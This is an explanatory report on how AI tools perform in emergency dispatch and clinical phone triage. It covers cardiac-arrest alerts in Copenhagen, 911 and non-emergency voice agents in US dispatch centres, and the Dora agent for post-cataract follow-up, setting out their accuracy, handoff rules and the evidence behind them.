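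However, nobody has tried having dispatchers act on every alert. Blomberg and colleagues modelled the effect by assuming that dispatchers would do this and otherwise work exactly as before. In practice, dispatchers who have to follow a machine may start to rely on it, and they could then be slower to suspect a cardiac arrest that it has missed. The trial can't measure this effect, known as automation bias. The estimate also leaves out the harm from telling callers to give chest compressions to people whose hearts are beating.

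False alarms may not explain why dispatchers ignored the alerts. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024), Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, where an earlier study had found that only 16% of suspected strokes were real. That is slightly worse than the Copenhagen software's record. Yet many of these dispatchers sent an ambulance whenever a protocol criterion was met, even if they doubted that the patient needed one. One difference is that the Oslo protocol was mandatory, so it protected dispatchers from blame if the ambulance turned out to be unnecessary. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had to decide for themselves whether to act on an alert, and presumably took the blame if they were wrong.

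The software also gave no reasons for its alerts. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that the developers wanted it to learn new signs of cardiac arrest from past calls, so an alert could rest on something the dispatcher hadn't noticed. Dispatchers had no way to tell the good alerts from the bad ones, which outnumbered them four or five to one. Feedback might have helped. Jamtli and colleagues believe that the lack of it made it harder for the Oslo dispatchers to improve. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have taught their dispatchers more about the alerts.

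### Calls that defeat both

A second observer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The best data on this come from Sweden, where Byrsell and co-workers trained a model on emergency calls from 2016 and tested it on recordings from 2018. The model processed the recordings as if they were live, but no dispatcher saw its output. It recognised 36% of cardiac arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. Its median time to recognition was 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. Over the whole call, the two recognised nearly the same share of arrests. This table, built from ILCOR's counts, shows how far they overlapped.

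| | Dispatcher recognised | Dispatcher missed | All arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognised | 677 | 52 | 729 |
| Model missed | 38 | 84 | 122 |
| All arrests | 715 | 136 | 851 |

If dispatchers had accepted every correct alert and kept all their own detections, they would have recognised 767 of the 851 arrests, or 90%, up from 84%. The model could therefore have added at most about six percentage points, and real dispatchers would presumably get only part of that gain. Dispatchers and the model both missed the other 84 arrests, compared with about 20 if their errors had been unrelated.

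The likely reason is that the dispatcher and the machine depend on the same caller. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software had missed. In 31% of these calls, the caller had described a completely different condition. In 28%, the caller reported that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. These problems also mislead people. Between 30% and 60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp or snore, which callers and dispatchers often mistake for normal breathing. ILCOR lists this as the barrier to recognition that studies mention most often.

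The same analysis makes the false alarms look a little more reasonable. In 28% of them the patient was reportedly unconscious, which is a good reason to suspect cardiac arrest. In another 13% the patient was already dead, with signs that resuscitation was pointless. Dispatchers lost nothing by disregarding these alerts, but the alerts weren't very far wrong either.

A machine might add more if it used information that the dispatcher doesn't have or can't easily use. The Copenhagen software classified the words of the call, so it couldn't pick up a gasp in the background. Researchers in Rennes tried to detect cardiac arrests from the acoustic qualities of the caller's voice in 820 calls. Their best model ranked a random arrest call above a random other call about 75% of the time. That is far from good enough to use alone, but it might help when combined with the words.

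*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway, that combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions. Of 14 strokes that dispatchers had failed to recognise, the model identified six from the transcript alone and nine when it also had the records. It was less useful for preventing unnecessary responses, since it ruled out stroke in only 9 of 41 calls where dispatchers had wrongly suspected one.

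These subgroups are tiny, and one researcher selected them. Across all calls, the model's sensitivity was 80.6% and its specificity was 79.6%. Strokes made up 54% of the calls it flagged, but the researchers had raised the share of strokes in the dataset to 23%. If one call in a hundred concerned a stroke, only about 4% of the model's alerts would be right, a much lower share than for the alerts that Copenhagen's dispatchers mostly did without. Iversen and colleagues used a default threshold, which they plan to tune, and they haven't yet compared the model with dispatchers on the full set of calls.

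### A tool that dispatchers did follow

Dispatchers sometimes heed a machine. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres of a tool for use when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk.

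The tool worked from the answers nurses entered in a form and their typed notes, and never processed the caller's voice, so this wasn't mainly a test of speech technology. The test matters here because it shows what dispatchers do with a machine's advice.

Dispatchers mostly followed the tool's advice, sending the ambulance to the patient it had marked in 80.9% of cases. Without the tool, they chose the patient it would have marked in 54.0% of cases. Their decisions were also somewhat better with the tool. Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the ambulance had the worst vital signs or tied for the worst. Dispatchers with the tool were correct in 68.3% of 1,245 cases, compared with 62.5% for those without it and 55.7% for choosing at random.

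The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed they used to fill in missing data could put it on either side of the threshold. They also stopped before reaching their planned sample of 1,500 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may have got round the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next comparison was made. Of these, 200 had first been assigned to the group without the tool, which suggests that some dispatchers tried again in the hope of seeing its recommendation.

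If so, these dispatchers wanted the tool's recommendation, understandably, since they had asked for it when they had to choose between patients. Following it meant picking one patient over another of similar priority, whereas following a Copenhagen alert meant interrupting a call to send a full emergency response. The median time from comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 without it, although Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

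Dispatchers accepted the tool's recommendations about equally often whether it marked them as high confidence (81.7%) or low confidence (80.3%), even though the high-confidence ones were correct more often (78.5% compared with 67.4%). The researchers estimated that dispatchers would have been correct in 72.2% of cases if they had followed every recommendation. They could have achieved most of the gain in accuracy by following only the high-confidence recommendations and using their own judgement for the rest.

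### People with machines, compared with either alone

The Swedish result resembles what researchers have found in other fields. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to fall short of the better one on tasks that involved making a decision, and when the AI alone outperformed the people. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers with the tool also scored between dispatchers alone (62.5%) and the tool's own choices (72.2%).

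In Copenhagen, dispatchers with alerts recognized fewer cardiac arrests than the software did alone, which again matches the meta-analysis. But neither was better overall, because the software raised more than six times as many false alarms as the dispatchers did. No service would let it send ambulances unsupervised on that record. For a service deciding whether to install such software, it is more useful to compare dispatchers with and without it, and by that comparison the software helped slightly at best.

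Little other evidence could settle the matter. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Lee and colleagues had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias. Eleven of the other studies developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. None of the 11 checked whether, for example, one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the predicted outcome.

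The machines in these studies weren't always better than people. One model classified calls with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. Another, tested on past cases, overrated urgency less often than call-centre specialists did (31.1% of cases against 45.7%) but underrated it more often (8.1% against 6.7%).

The evidence is also old for this field. The Copenhagen trial ended in 2019, and only two of the 18 studies used a large language model as their main model, neither of them on real calls. Newer software might well raise fewer false alarms, which would make its alerts more useful to dispatchers. It would still have to recognise speech in emergency calls, which is difficult. On a set of simulated French emergency calls, Whisper had a word error rate of 35.8%, compared with 16.1% for a recogniser tuned to such calls.

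Dispatch centres can also improve without AI. ILCOR's *BLS 2025 COSTR Full Chapter* (2025) recommends that they use a standard algorithm or standard criteria to identify cardiac arrest, and suggests that they track how many arrests they miss. It makes no recommendation about AI for this purpose.

Byrsell's thesis compares Swedish dispatchers' calls before and after they received training and a new decision support system that involved no AI. Afterwards, they recognised 92% of the cardiac arrests that could be recognised, up from 85%, and got chest compressions started in 75% of calls, up from 61%. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may also have changed. The share of all arrests they recognised rose only from 79% to 82%, which could be chance, and the median time to send an ambulance increased from 88 seconds to 110.

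## What happens when a machine answers an emergency or police line first?

In New Orleans, a voice agent answers some 911 calls before any person does, but it asks only one question, and any answer except "yes" sends the caller back to wait for a person. On non-emergency lines elsewhere in the United States, voice agents hold the whole conversation. Agencies and vendors say these agents handle from a fifth to nearly all of the calls, but those figures don't show how many emergencies the agents missed.

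Unlike callers in the Copenhagen trial, people who phone these lines can hang up without having spoken to anyone, so the rules for passing a call to a person matter much more.

### One question in New Orleans

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) runs New Orleans' 911 service and uses a tool from Carbyne, which makes software for emergency call centres. According to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, OPCD and Carbyne looked for the cause of sudden surges in calls and found that a single rush-hour crash could bring hundreds of calls. Someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind those calls.

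OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Someone has reported a car crash, and responders know about it.
2. A new 911 call comes from within 200 metres of the crash while every call-taker is busy. If either condition fails, the agent stays out of the call.
3. The agent says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
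4. If the caller replies with anything but "yes", in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a person.
5. If the caller says "yes", the agent explains that the centre knows about the accident. It tells callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells the rest that they may hang up.

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares, or several city blocks, so some calls from inside it will be unrelated to the crash. The table shows how the procedure handles six invented callers.

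| Caller's situation | Likely reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has collapsed in a nearby flat | "No" | Waits for a person |
| Too frightened to follow the question | Something unclear | Waits for a person |
| Hurt in the reported crash | "Yes" | Hears the advice to stay on the line |
| Drove past the reported crash | "Yes" | Hangs up, which shortens the queue |
| Drove past a second crash a block away | "Yes", by mistake | May hang up without reporting it |
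| Saw smoke from one of the cars and assumes the centre knows | "Yes" | May hang up without mentioning it |

The procedure handles most misunderstandings well. If the phone's location is wrong or speech recognition garbles the reply, the result probably won't be a clear "yes", so the call goes to a person and the caller loses only a few seconds. OPCD can be this cautious because the agent handles only one task. On a general enquiry line, an agent that sent every unclear reply to a person would transfer a large share of its calls.

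A mistaken "yes" is harder to catch. The advice to stay on the line gives callers a second chance, but only if they know what the centre hasn't heard yet. OPCD also doesn't explain how the agent handles a mixed reply, such as "Yes, but there's another one further up".

People make this kind of mistake too. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, recalls a crew treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. The dispatchers first assumed it was the same incident. Then someone wondered why a caller would still be reporting it 20 minutes later, with helicopters overhead, and it turned out to be another crash. Wood doubts an AI system would have noticed. The New Orleans agent could not have, because it leaves the caller to decide whether the incidents are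 the same.

The agent steps in only when every call-taker is busy, so someone calling about a different emergency has to answer a question about a car accident and then wait for a person. OPCD doesn't say how long these callers wait or whether they keep their place in the queue. They probably still benefit overall, because fewer people calling about the accident are ahead of them. Karl Fasold, OPCD's executive director, estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day.

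### The Bourbon Street calls

The procedure also depends on the first report being right. In January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told GovTech that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and passed them to a person, and that for about 20 seconds the centre recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash. Nothing in that account suggests that the mistake delayed the response. But if the error had remained, the agent could have asked later callers whether they were calling about the accident, and witnesses to the attack might well have said yes.

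It isn't clear why the agent answered those two calls. OPCD now says the agent takes a call only if someone has already reported a crash within 200 metres. Perhaps a police officer had logged one, or the rule was looser at the time. GovTech describes the tool as sending every call near a crash to the agent, and doesn't mention the condition that all call-takers must be busy.

OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but gives no results. Since the centre records every call, it could take a sample of those that ended after a "yes" and check them for new information or a second incident. The agency's statements differ on how long it has used the tool. Its explainer gives a start date of autumn 2023, but in August 2026 Fasold wrote in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that OPCD had used it for two years.

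Many people heard of the tool through an inaccurate story. Tyler (2026) wrote in the Shreveport Times article *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* that an AI agent might answer readers' emergency calls "instead of a human". Tyler mentioned that callers with a different problem would reach a person, but not that the agent answers only calls made near a reported crash when no human call-taker is free. The newspaper later corrected the article, but by then the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek had run similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*.

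### Lines where the agent holds the conversation

Fasold told Axios that OPCD would be much quicker to use AI on its non-emergency line, where a mistake would be "an inconvenience" rather than a tragedy. That is true of most calls to such lines, but some are emergencies. In Snohomish County, Washington, the dispatch agency SNO911 started using a voice agent called Ava on the day of a severe storm in late 2024. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that the line received about 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours, and that Ava transferred 149 of them (about 6%) as possible emergencies. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors.

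An agent on a non-emergency line therefore has to handle complaints about barking dogs and parked cars, and also notice callers who should have dialled 911. Nearly all the published results concern how agents handle the routine complaints.

San Diego County's sheriff put a voice agent on a line that receives nearly 400,000 calls a year. The agent finds out what callers want and sends them to the right place, often a person. Figueroa (2026) reports in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that a week after the launch in March 2026, the Sheriff's Office said almost 20% of calls had bypassed its 911 dispatchers. On one Tuesday, callers who did need a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 on the same day a year earlier. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one day in each year.

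Motorola Solutions, a vendor, gives a much higher figure for the same office. Its *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* doesn't define "deflect", and its product can send callers to dispatchers who work from home, so some of the 71% may have spoken to a person. Its account is also hard to reconcile with GovTech's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*. Motorola describes a system that took five weeks to deploy and went live around the clock in February, while GovTech describes one from the company Hyper that went live on 6 March after a year of preparation. Motorola doesn't explain how the two are related, and gives the line's yearly volume as 250,000 calls in one place and 350,000 in another.

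In Lake County, Indiana, an agent also called Ava took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the callers still needed a person.

Snohomish County has published the most useful record. SNO911's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts calls to Ava and other non-emergency calls in separate rows of its call table. If the rows don't overlap, Ava took 54% of the non-emergency calls in 2025. The table below adds figures for Oregon's Willamette Valley, from Norcross's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026); Monterey County, California, from NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*; and Volusia County, Florida, from FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*.

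| Line | Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego County, first week | Almost 20% | Calls that bypassed 911 dispatchers | Sheriff's Office |
| San Diego County, later | 71% | "Deflection", undefined | Motorola Solutions |
| Lake County | Over 35,000 calls | Calls the agent took | CBS News |
| Snohomish County, 2025 | 87,553 of 162,093 (54%) | Calls logged under the agent | SNO911 |
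| Willamette Valley, about one month | 60.7% | Calls the agent was "handling" | Fire official who spoke for the centre |
| Monterey County, April 2024 | 2,920 of 9,635 (30.3%) | Calls resolved without a call-taker | County's 911 director |
| Volusia County | 98.5% | Non-emergency reports "successfully" resolved | County officials |

Only Monterey County's figure clearly measures the share of calls closed without a person's involvement. The other figures can't be ranked against it, or against each other, because a call that the agent "handled" might have ended with a text message, a transfer to animal control or a report for a dispatcher to read.

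FOX 13 reports that Ava has processed more than 200,000 calls in Snohomish County, and KIRO 7 reports more than 220,000, but SNO911's own table adds up to 98,513 through the end of 2025. Either traffic rose steeply in 2026 or the agency counts calls differently when it speaks to reporters.

Agencies also hope these agents will help 911 callers, since the same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency lines. In its *Monthly Report April 2026* (2026), the Colorado dispatch centre Jeffcom credits its agent with faster 911 answering. It had met its 15-second target for seven months running. In Snohomish County, the share of 911 calls answered within 20 seconds barely changed, from 98.1% in 2024, when Ava ran for only the last weeks of the year, to 98.2% in 2025. Dispatchers had little room to improve on that measure, so the benefit may have gone to non-emergency callers, who used to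 wait 10 to 15 minutes, or to the dispatchers themselves.

### How a call gets to a person

The simplest trigger for a handoff is a keyword. San Diego's earlier system relied on keywords, and Motorola says the system mistook "fireworks" for a fire. A keyword system can also miss an emergency when callers describe it in words that aren't on the list. Wood gives the example of "This patient's got the sugar", a common way in some places to report a diabetic emergency.

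Arlington County, Virginia, built a more careful version, which Kane describes in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. The county spent about 30 days asking callers to state their reason for calling, then grouped phrases with the same meaning. When a new caller's words match a group, the system asks whether they are calling about that subject, such as storm damage. If they say no, it transfers them to a person. If they say yes, it offers to text them a link, and callers who opt out join the queue for a call-taker. As in New Orleans, the confirming question lets callers correct the machine before it acts.

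Newer agents interpret the caller's whole statement instead of matching phrases, which makes it harder to specify in advance when they should transfer a call. One solution is for the software to score its confidence in what the caller needs and transfer the call if the score falls below a threshold. In San Diego, the agent queues callers for a dispatcher when it can't determine how to handle their calls. Lowering the threshold sends fewer routine calls to people but leaves more difficult calls with the machine. A threshold doesn't help when the agent gives a wrong interpretation a high score, as it would with a caller who describes a stroke as feeling tired and clumsy.

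Some centres also rely on sound. Brian Carrara, the fire official who spoke for the Willamette Valley centre, told Norcross that the agent would transfer a call if it detected a gunshot, and that it could detect anxiety in a caller's voice. Carrara gave no test results for either claim. Such results would be useful because audio models often failed to act on warning sounds in Mangla's tests.

Callers can usually ask for a person, though some centres make this harder than others. In the Willamette Valley, saying "dispatcher" three times triggers the transfer. In San Diego, callers can simply ask, but then they wait in the same queue as everyone else who needs a dispatcher. Neither arrangement suits callers who don't realise their problem is urgent, because they have no reason to ask.

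A centre can also decide in advance that calls on certain subjects always go to a person. SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), written before the launch and named after Ava's maker, said that if Ava couldn't fully deal with a situation, it would tell the caller to expect a follow-up. By December, a notice from SNO911 (2024) described a safer rule, under which Ava would transfer the call to a dispatcher if it had trouble understanding the caller or if the subject was on the agency's list of exemptions.

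Some handoffs have worked. In ClickOrlando's *Isn't here to take your job* (2025), a Florida sheriff described a call about a crash, first reported as having no injuries, that the agent transferred to a 911 dispatcher when the passenger mentioned chest pains. In CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*, reporters phoned a Wisconsin line about chest pain, and the agent transferred them too. These cases were easy because the callers named a symptom that any list of emergencies would include.

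### What the dispatcher receives

According to CRESA's *Meet AVA*, when a voice agent in Clark County, Washington, transfers an urgent call, it passes on the information it has gathered so that the caller doesn't have to start again. This saves time if the information is right, but a dispatcher who doesn't ask again won't catch a misheard house number.

For calls that seem routine, the agent writes a report. In Snohomish County, the dispatcher gets a digital "card" with the details and a full transcript, and can copy it into the dispatch system, where "Generated by Aurelian" appears as the first line. FOX 13's reporter made a mock call about a car parked in a fire lane. The call took about three minutes, and at the end Ava explained that a dispatcher would review it and follow up if needed.

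People still review many of the calls that an agent completes. In Waukesha County, dispatchers review all the non-emergency calls that the agent processes, according to the county's *WCC Biannual Report January 2026* (2026). In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, dispatchers review those that need a public safety response, according to Gov1's *Mich. communications center introduces AI 'dispatcher' to answer some calls*.

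This safeguard is stronger than checking a small sample. It could catch an agent that wrote down "chest feels tight" and failed to act on it. But the dispatcher reads the card after the caller has hung up, and the agencies don't say how long a card goes unread during a storm. The card also doesn't record how the caller sounded.

### Why a high share of closed calls doesn't show safety

An agent that misses an emergency may close the call and record it as a success. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 calls to a non-emergency line are really emergencies. One agent transfers 400 calls, including all 20 emergencies, and closes the other 60%. Another transfers 290, including 15 of the emergencies, and closes 71%. The second agent has the higher closure rate, but it leaves five people with emergencies without help.

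Removing handoffs to people can also raise the share of calls the agent handles. Motorola says San Diego reached its 71% by repeatedly finding types of call that the agent was transferring "unnecessarily" and setting it up to handle them. This is sensible for questions about who is in jail, which turned out to be one of the most common reasons for calling. But someone has to check how each change affects the rare urgent call of the same type, and the deflection rate will rise even if nobody does.

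The most important measure of the agent is its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it recognises. This can't be calculated from the 149 transfers during Snohomish County's storm, because an unknown number were false alarms and nobody has reported how many emergencies were among the other 2,350 or so calls. To find out, a centre would have to review the closed calls, perhaps starting with callers who dialled 911 soon afterwards.

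Random checks would need to cover many calls. If reviewers listened to 1,000 closed calls and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that closed as many calls as Ava took in Snohomish County in 2025 would miss about 260 emergencies a year.

These agencies' statements report no missed emergencies, but none comes with a published audit. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the New Orleans tool as a hazard because harm is plausible but no reports of it were found. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a caller whose emergency went unnoticed may never learn that a machine misjudged it. OPCD also doesn't explicitly tell 911 callers that they are speaking to an AI system, though GovTech describes the voice as obviously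 not human.

The fair comparison is with the service callers had before. The Willamette Valley centre was leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes, during which they couldn't report an emergency to anyone. An agent that answers immediately and misses some emergencies might still get help to more people than a long queue would. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures, which don't include how many callers in the old queues had emergencies or how long those callers took to reach a dispatcher.

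### Staff shortages and objections

Dispatch centres mostly justify these agents by citing staff shortages. Fasold estimates that OPCD is about 40% understaffed. San Diego's sheriff had 17 openings among 115 dispatcher positions, and plans to fill ten of them with people who answer non-emergency calls from home. That job has lower pay and shorter training. Max Keenan, who co-founded Aurelian, told FOX 13 that centres train dispatchers to an elite standard and then use them for minor work.

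National surveys support the general picture, although a vendor helps run the best-known series. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023) reports, based on 841 responses, that 82% of centres were understaffed and struggling to hire. Carbyne, which supplies the New Orleans tool, ran that survey with NENA, a professional association for 911 staff. In NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), burnout had replaced staff shortages as the main concern. An agent that takes over noise complaints could help with either problem, provided staff don't spend the time it saves reading its reports.

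People who do the work have doubts about what the agents can hear. In Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*, Lynch, an official in La Crosse County, which also uses Ava, says that dispatchers pick up changes in inflection and background noises, and doesn't expect AI to take over that part of the job. Wood worries most about callers who can't speak freely. Someone who dials 911 and orders a pizza may be reporting domestic violence with the attacker in the room, and an agent that took the order literally could do great harm. In New Orleans, that caller would go back to the human queue because they hadn't said "yes". On a line where the agent converses freely, the outcome depends on whether it recognises the order as a coded call for help.

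Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, told Northeastern Global News that agencies should guard against "mission creep", such as letting an AI system handle 911 calls entirely. GovTech reports Fasold as saying that the agent will never take real emergency calls, but Fasold's own written statement says that OPCD won't extend it to other kinds of 911 call "until and unless we can ensure its functionality". Nick Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University in New Orleans, is less worried and thinks AI can free up government resources in "very well-contained applications". The crash question fits that description much better than an open conversation with anyone who phones the police.

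Dispatch centres seem ready to go further than New Orleans has, at least on non-emergency lines. A December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). That figure includes centres that are only considering AI, and it covers AI of any kind, so the share using a voice agent must be smaller. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Transcription and translation leave a dispatcher on the line, but a voice agent that answers non-emergency calls has to recognise by itself when a call isn't routine.

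## Can a phone agent decide which patients a clinician needs to see?

After routine cataract surgery, a phone agent can decide fairly well which patients a clinician should call back. The best-studied agent, Dora, rarely clears a patient whom a clinician listening to the same call would want to follow up. But Dora and the clinician miss the same problems, mostly symptomless ones that only an eye examination finds.

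Cataract surgery replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Few patients have complications, so hospitals spend much of their follow-up time on people who are recovering well. Ufonia, which makes Dora, hopes to reduce that time. Its employees helped write most of the studies discussed here.

### How Dora sorts patients

*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a call works. Three of the paper's seven authors work for Ufonia.

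1. Dora introduces itself and checks the patient's identity.
2. It asks about five symptoms: redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view).
3. A classifier matches each answer to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye", and scores its confidence in the match. If the score is below a threshold, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to two times.
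4. Dora labels each symptom as absent, present but not significant, present and significant, or inconclusive.
5. The patient can ask questions.
6. Fixed rules turn the labels into "no clinical concerns" or "potential clinical concerns". A missing answer, or a question that Dora can't handle, counts as a potential concern.

Patients with potential concerns go to a clinician. The rule about missing answers is a sensible precaution, but it only works when the software detects that it has failed to interpret an answer.

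### When a language model holds the conversation

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed rules also guide the conversation in the version that English-speaking NHS patients receive. In a planned trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, a language model will instead check the patient's identity, ask about symptoms, answer questions and summarise the answers. A fixed algorithm will still sort patients into "pass" and "fail", and clinicians will still review the reports.

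Patients should be able to speak more freely with the new version, but nobody can check in advance everything it might say. The older Dora had a limited list of sentences, so the Dutch researchers could check that each one was translated correctly. The triage rules also depend on what the language model collects. When the model skips the question about redness, the rules will refer the patient only if the model reports the answer as missing.

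*Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) gives an example from a different eye-triage agent, in which a caller reported new floaters after a gas bubble in the eye had gone away. One version of the agent never asked about recent surgery and rated the case as urgent. A version trained for the task asked, learned that the caller had recently had a procedure for a detached retina, and correctly rated the case as an emergency. A reviewer reading the first conversation might have guessed from the gas bubble that the caller had had surgery, but would not have found out when or why it was done.

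An agent can also lose its place when a patient interrupts. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) tested four fast language models on simulated, text-only follow-up calls. Four of the six authors work for Ufonia. In one test, the patient asked about sensitivity to light, then changed the subject partway through the answer. No model gave all the required advice in any of its 30 interrupted calls. Without the interruption, three models gave all of it in every call and the fourth in 26 of 30. When patients interrupted a question about redness, the models failed to ask it properly in 0% to 83% of calls, depending on the model and the type of interruption.

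Such abrupt changes of subject seem to be uncommon. In 35 real calls, the researchers found 27 places where the patient and agent spoke at the same time during an important part of the conversation, and only three were of this kind. More often, patients started to respond before the agent had finished speaking. If a patient says "no" before the end of the question about redness, "no redness" could end up in the report, and the triage rules would treat that as a real answer.

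### An ophthalmologist on every call

The main British study, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (2024), used live monitoring. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues recruited patients at hospitals in Oxford and London between September 2021 and January 2022. Of 767 suitable patients, 225 agreed to take part, and the analysis included 202 of them. The researchers excluded people who had hearing impairment or cognitive difficulties or didn't speak fluent English, so the participants were probably easier than average for Dora to understand.

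Dora phoned each patient about four weeks after surgery while one of two ophthalmologists listened. The ophthalmologists couldn't see Dora's decisions and made their own, which determined each patient's care. The table compares Dora's decisions with the ophthalmologists' for the 195 completed calls.

| | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Ophthalmologist: review | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: discharge | 113 | 4 | 117 |
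| Dora: review | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| All calls | 131 | 64 | 195 |

Dora's sensitivity was 93.8% (60 of 64) and its specificity was 86.3% (113 of 131). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76 out of a maximum of 1. When clinicians phoned the four patients whom only Dora had recommended for discharge, none needed further review.

Most disagreements arose because Dora misunderstood or mistranscribed an answer, especially a mixed one such as "no, yes". The ophthalmologists, who listened to the audio, understood more of what patients said. Across 995 symptom checks, Dora had no usable answer 47 times and the ophthalmologists 10 times.

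It is less clear how often the ophthalmologists had to step in. Under the trial's registry entry, University of Plymouth's *Autonomous Telephone Follow-up After Cataract Surgery*, they could interrupt if the system failed, the patient struggled or Dora didn't collect enough information, and the researchers planned to count these interventions. Meinert and colleagues report that Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls autonomously, but they don't give a separate count of interventions. They list the other seven calls as incomplete, three of them during the identity check, and some of those patients may have hung up. If "autonomously" means without any help, the ophthalmologists intervened in at most 3.5% of calls.

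Two of the authors worked for Ufonia during the study, one as a director and shareholder. The two ophthalmologists who supervised the calls joined the company afterwards. Public money paid for the research. The ophthalmologists could not see Dora's decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but they knew they were judging a machine's calls, and only one of them judged each call.

The trial included no cases of retinal detachment or endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye, so it could not measure Dora's sensitivity to them. These complications are among the most important to catch in a follow-up call.

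### Three ways to check the same agent

In Maastricht, Wanten and colleagues compared Dora with several kinds of human check. Each of the 105 patients was due a call from Dora one week and four weeks after surgery, as well as ordinary care. The results depended heavily on which human check Dora was compared with.

| Time after surgery | Dora compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Clinician hearing the recording (100 patients) | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 78.6% |
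| 1 week | Clinician's own phone consultation (87 patients) | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 41.9% |
| 4 weeks | Clinician hearing the recording (98 patients) | Sensitivity 93.6%, specificity 77.6% |
| 4 weeks | In-person visit | Dora missed problems in four patients |

The two sensitivities of 100% are based on very different numbers of patients. The clinician who listened to the week 1 recordings wanted about 44 patients reviewed (calculated from the published percentages), and Dora flagged all of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 100%. In the ordinary phone consultations, clinicians had a concern about only one patient. Dora flagged that patient too, but the interval is 20.7% to 100%, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about how many problems Dora would miss.

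The results are more informative about false alarms. Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients, but the clinicians who phoned them had no concerns about 50, giving a positive predictive value of 2%.

The clinician with the recordings wanted many more patients reviewed than the clinicians on the phone did. This may be partly because the phone consultations counted as a concern only if they led to a change in care, such as extra eye drops or another visit. The clinicians on the phone could also ask their own follow-up questions. If a patient mentioned blurry vision, they could find out whether it was getting better, whereas someone with a recording has only the answers to Dora's questions. A reviewer of recorded calls may therefore raise the same false alarms as the agent and miss the same problems.

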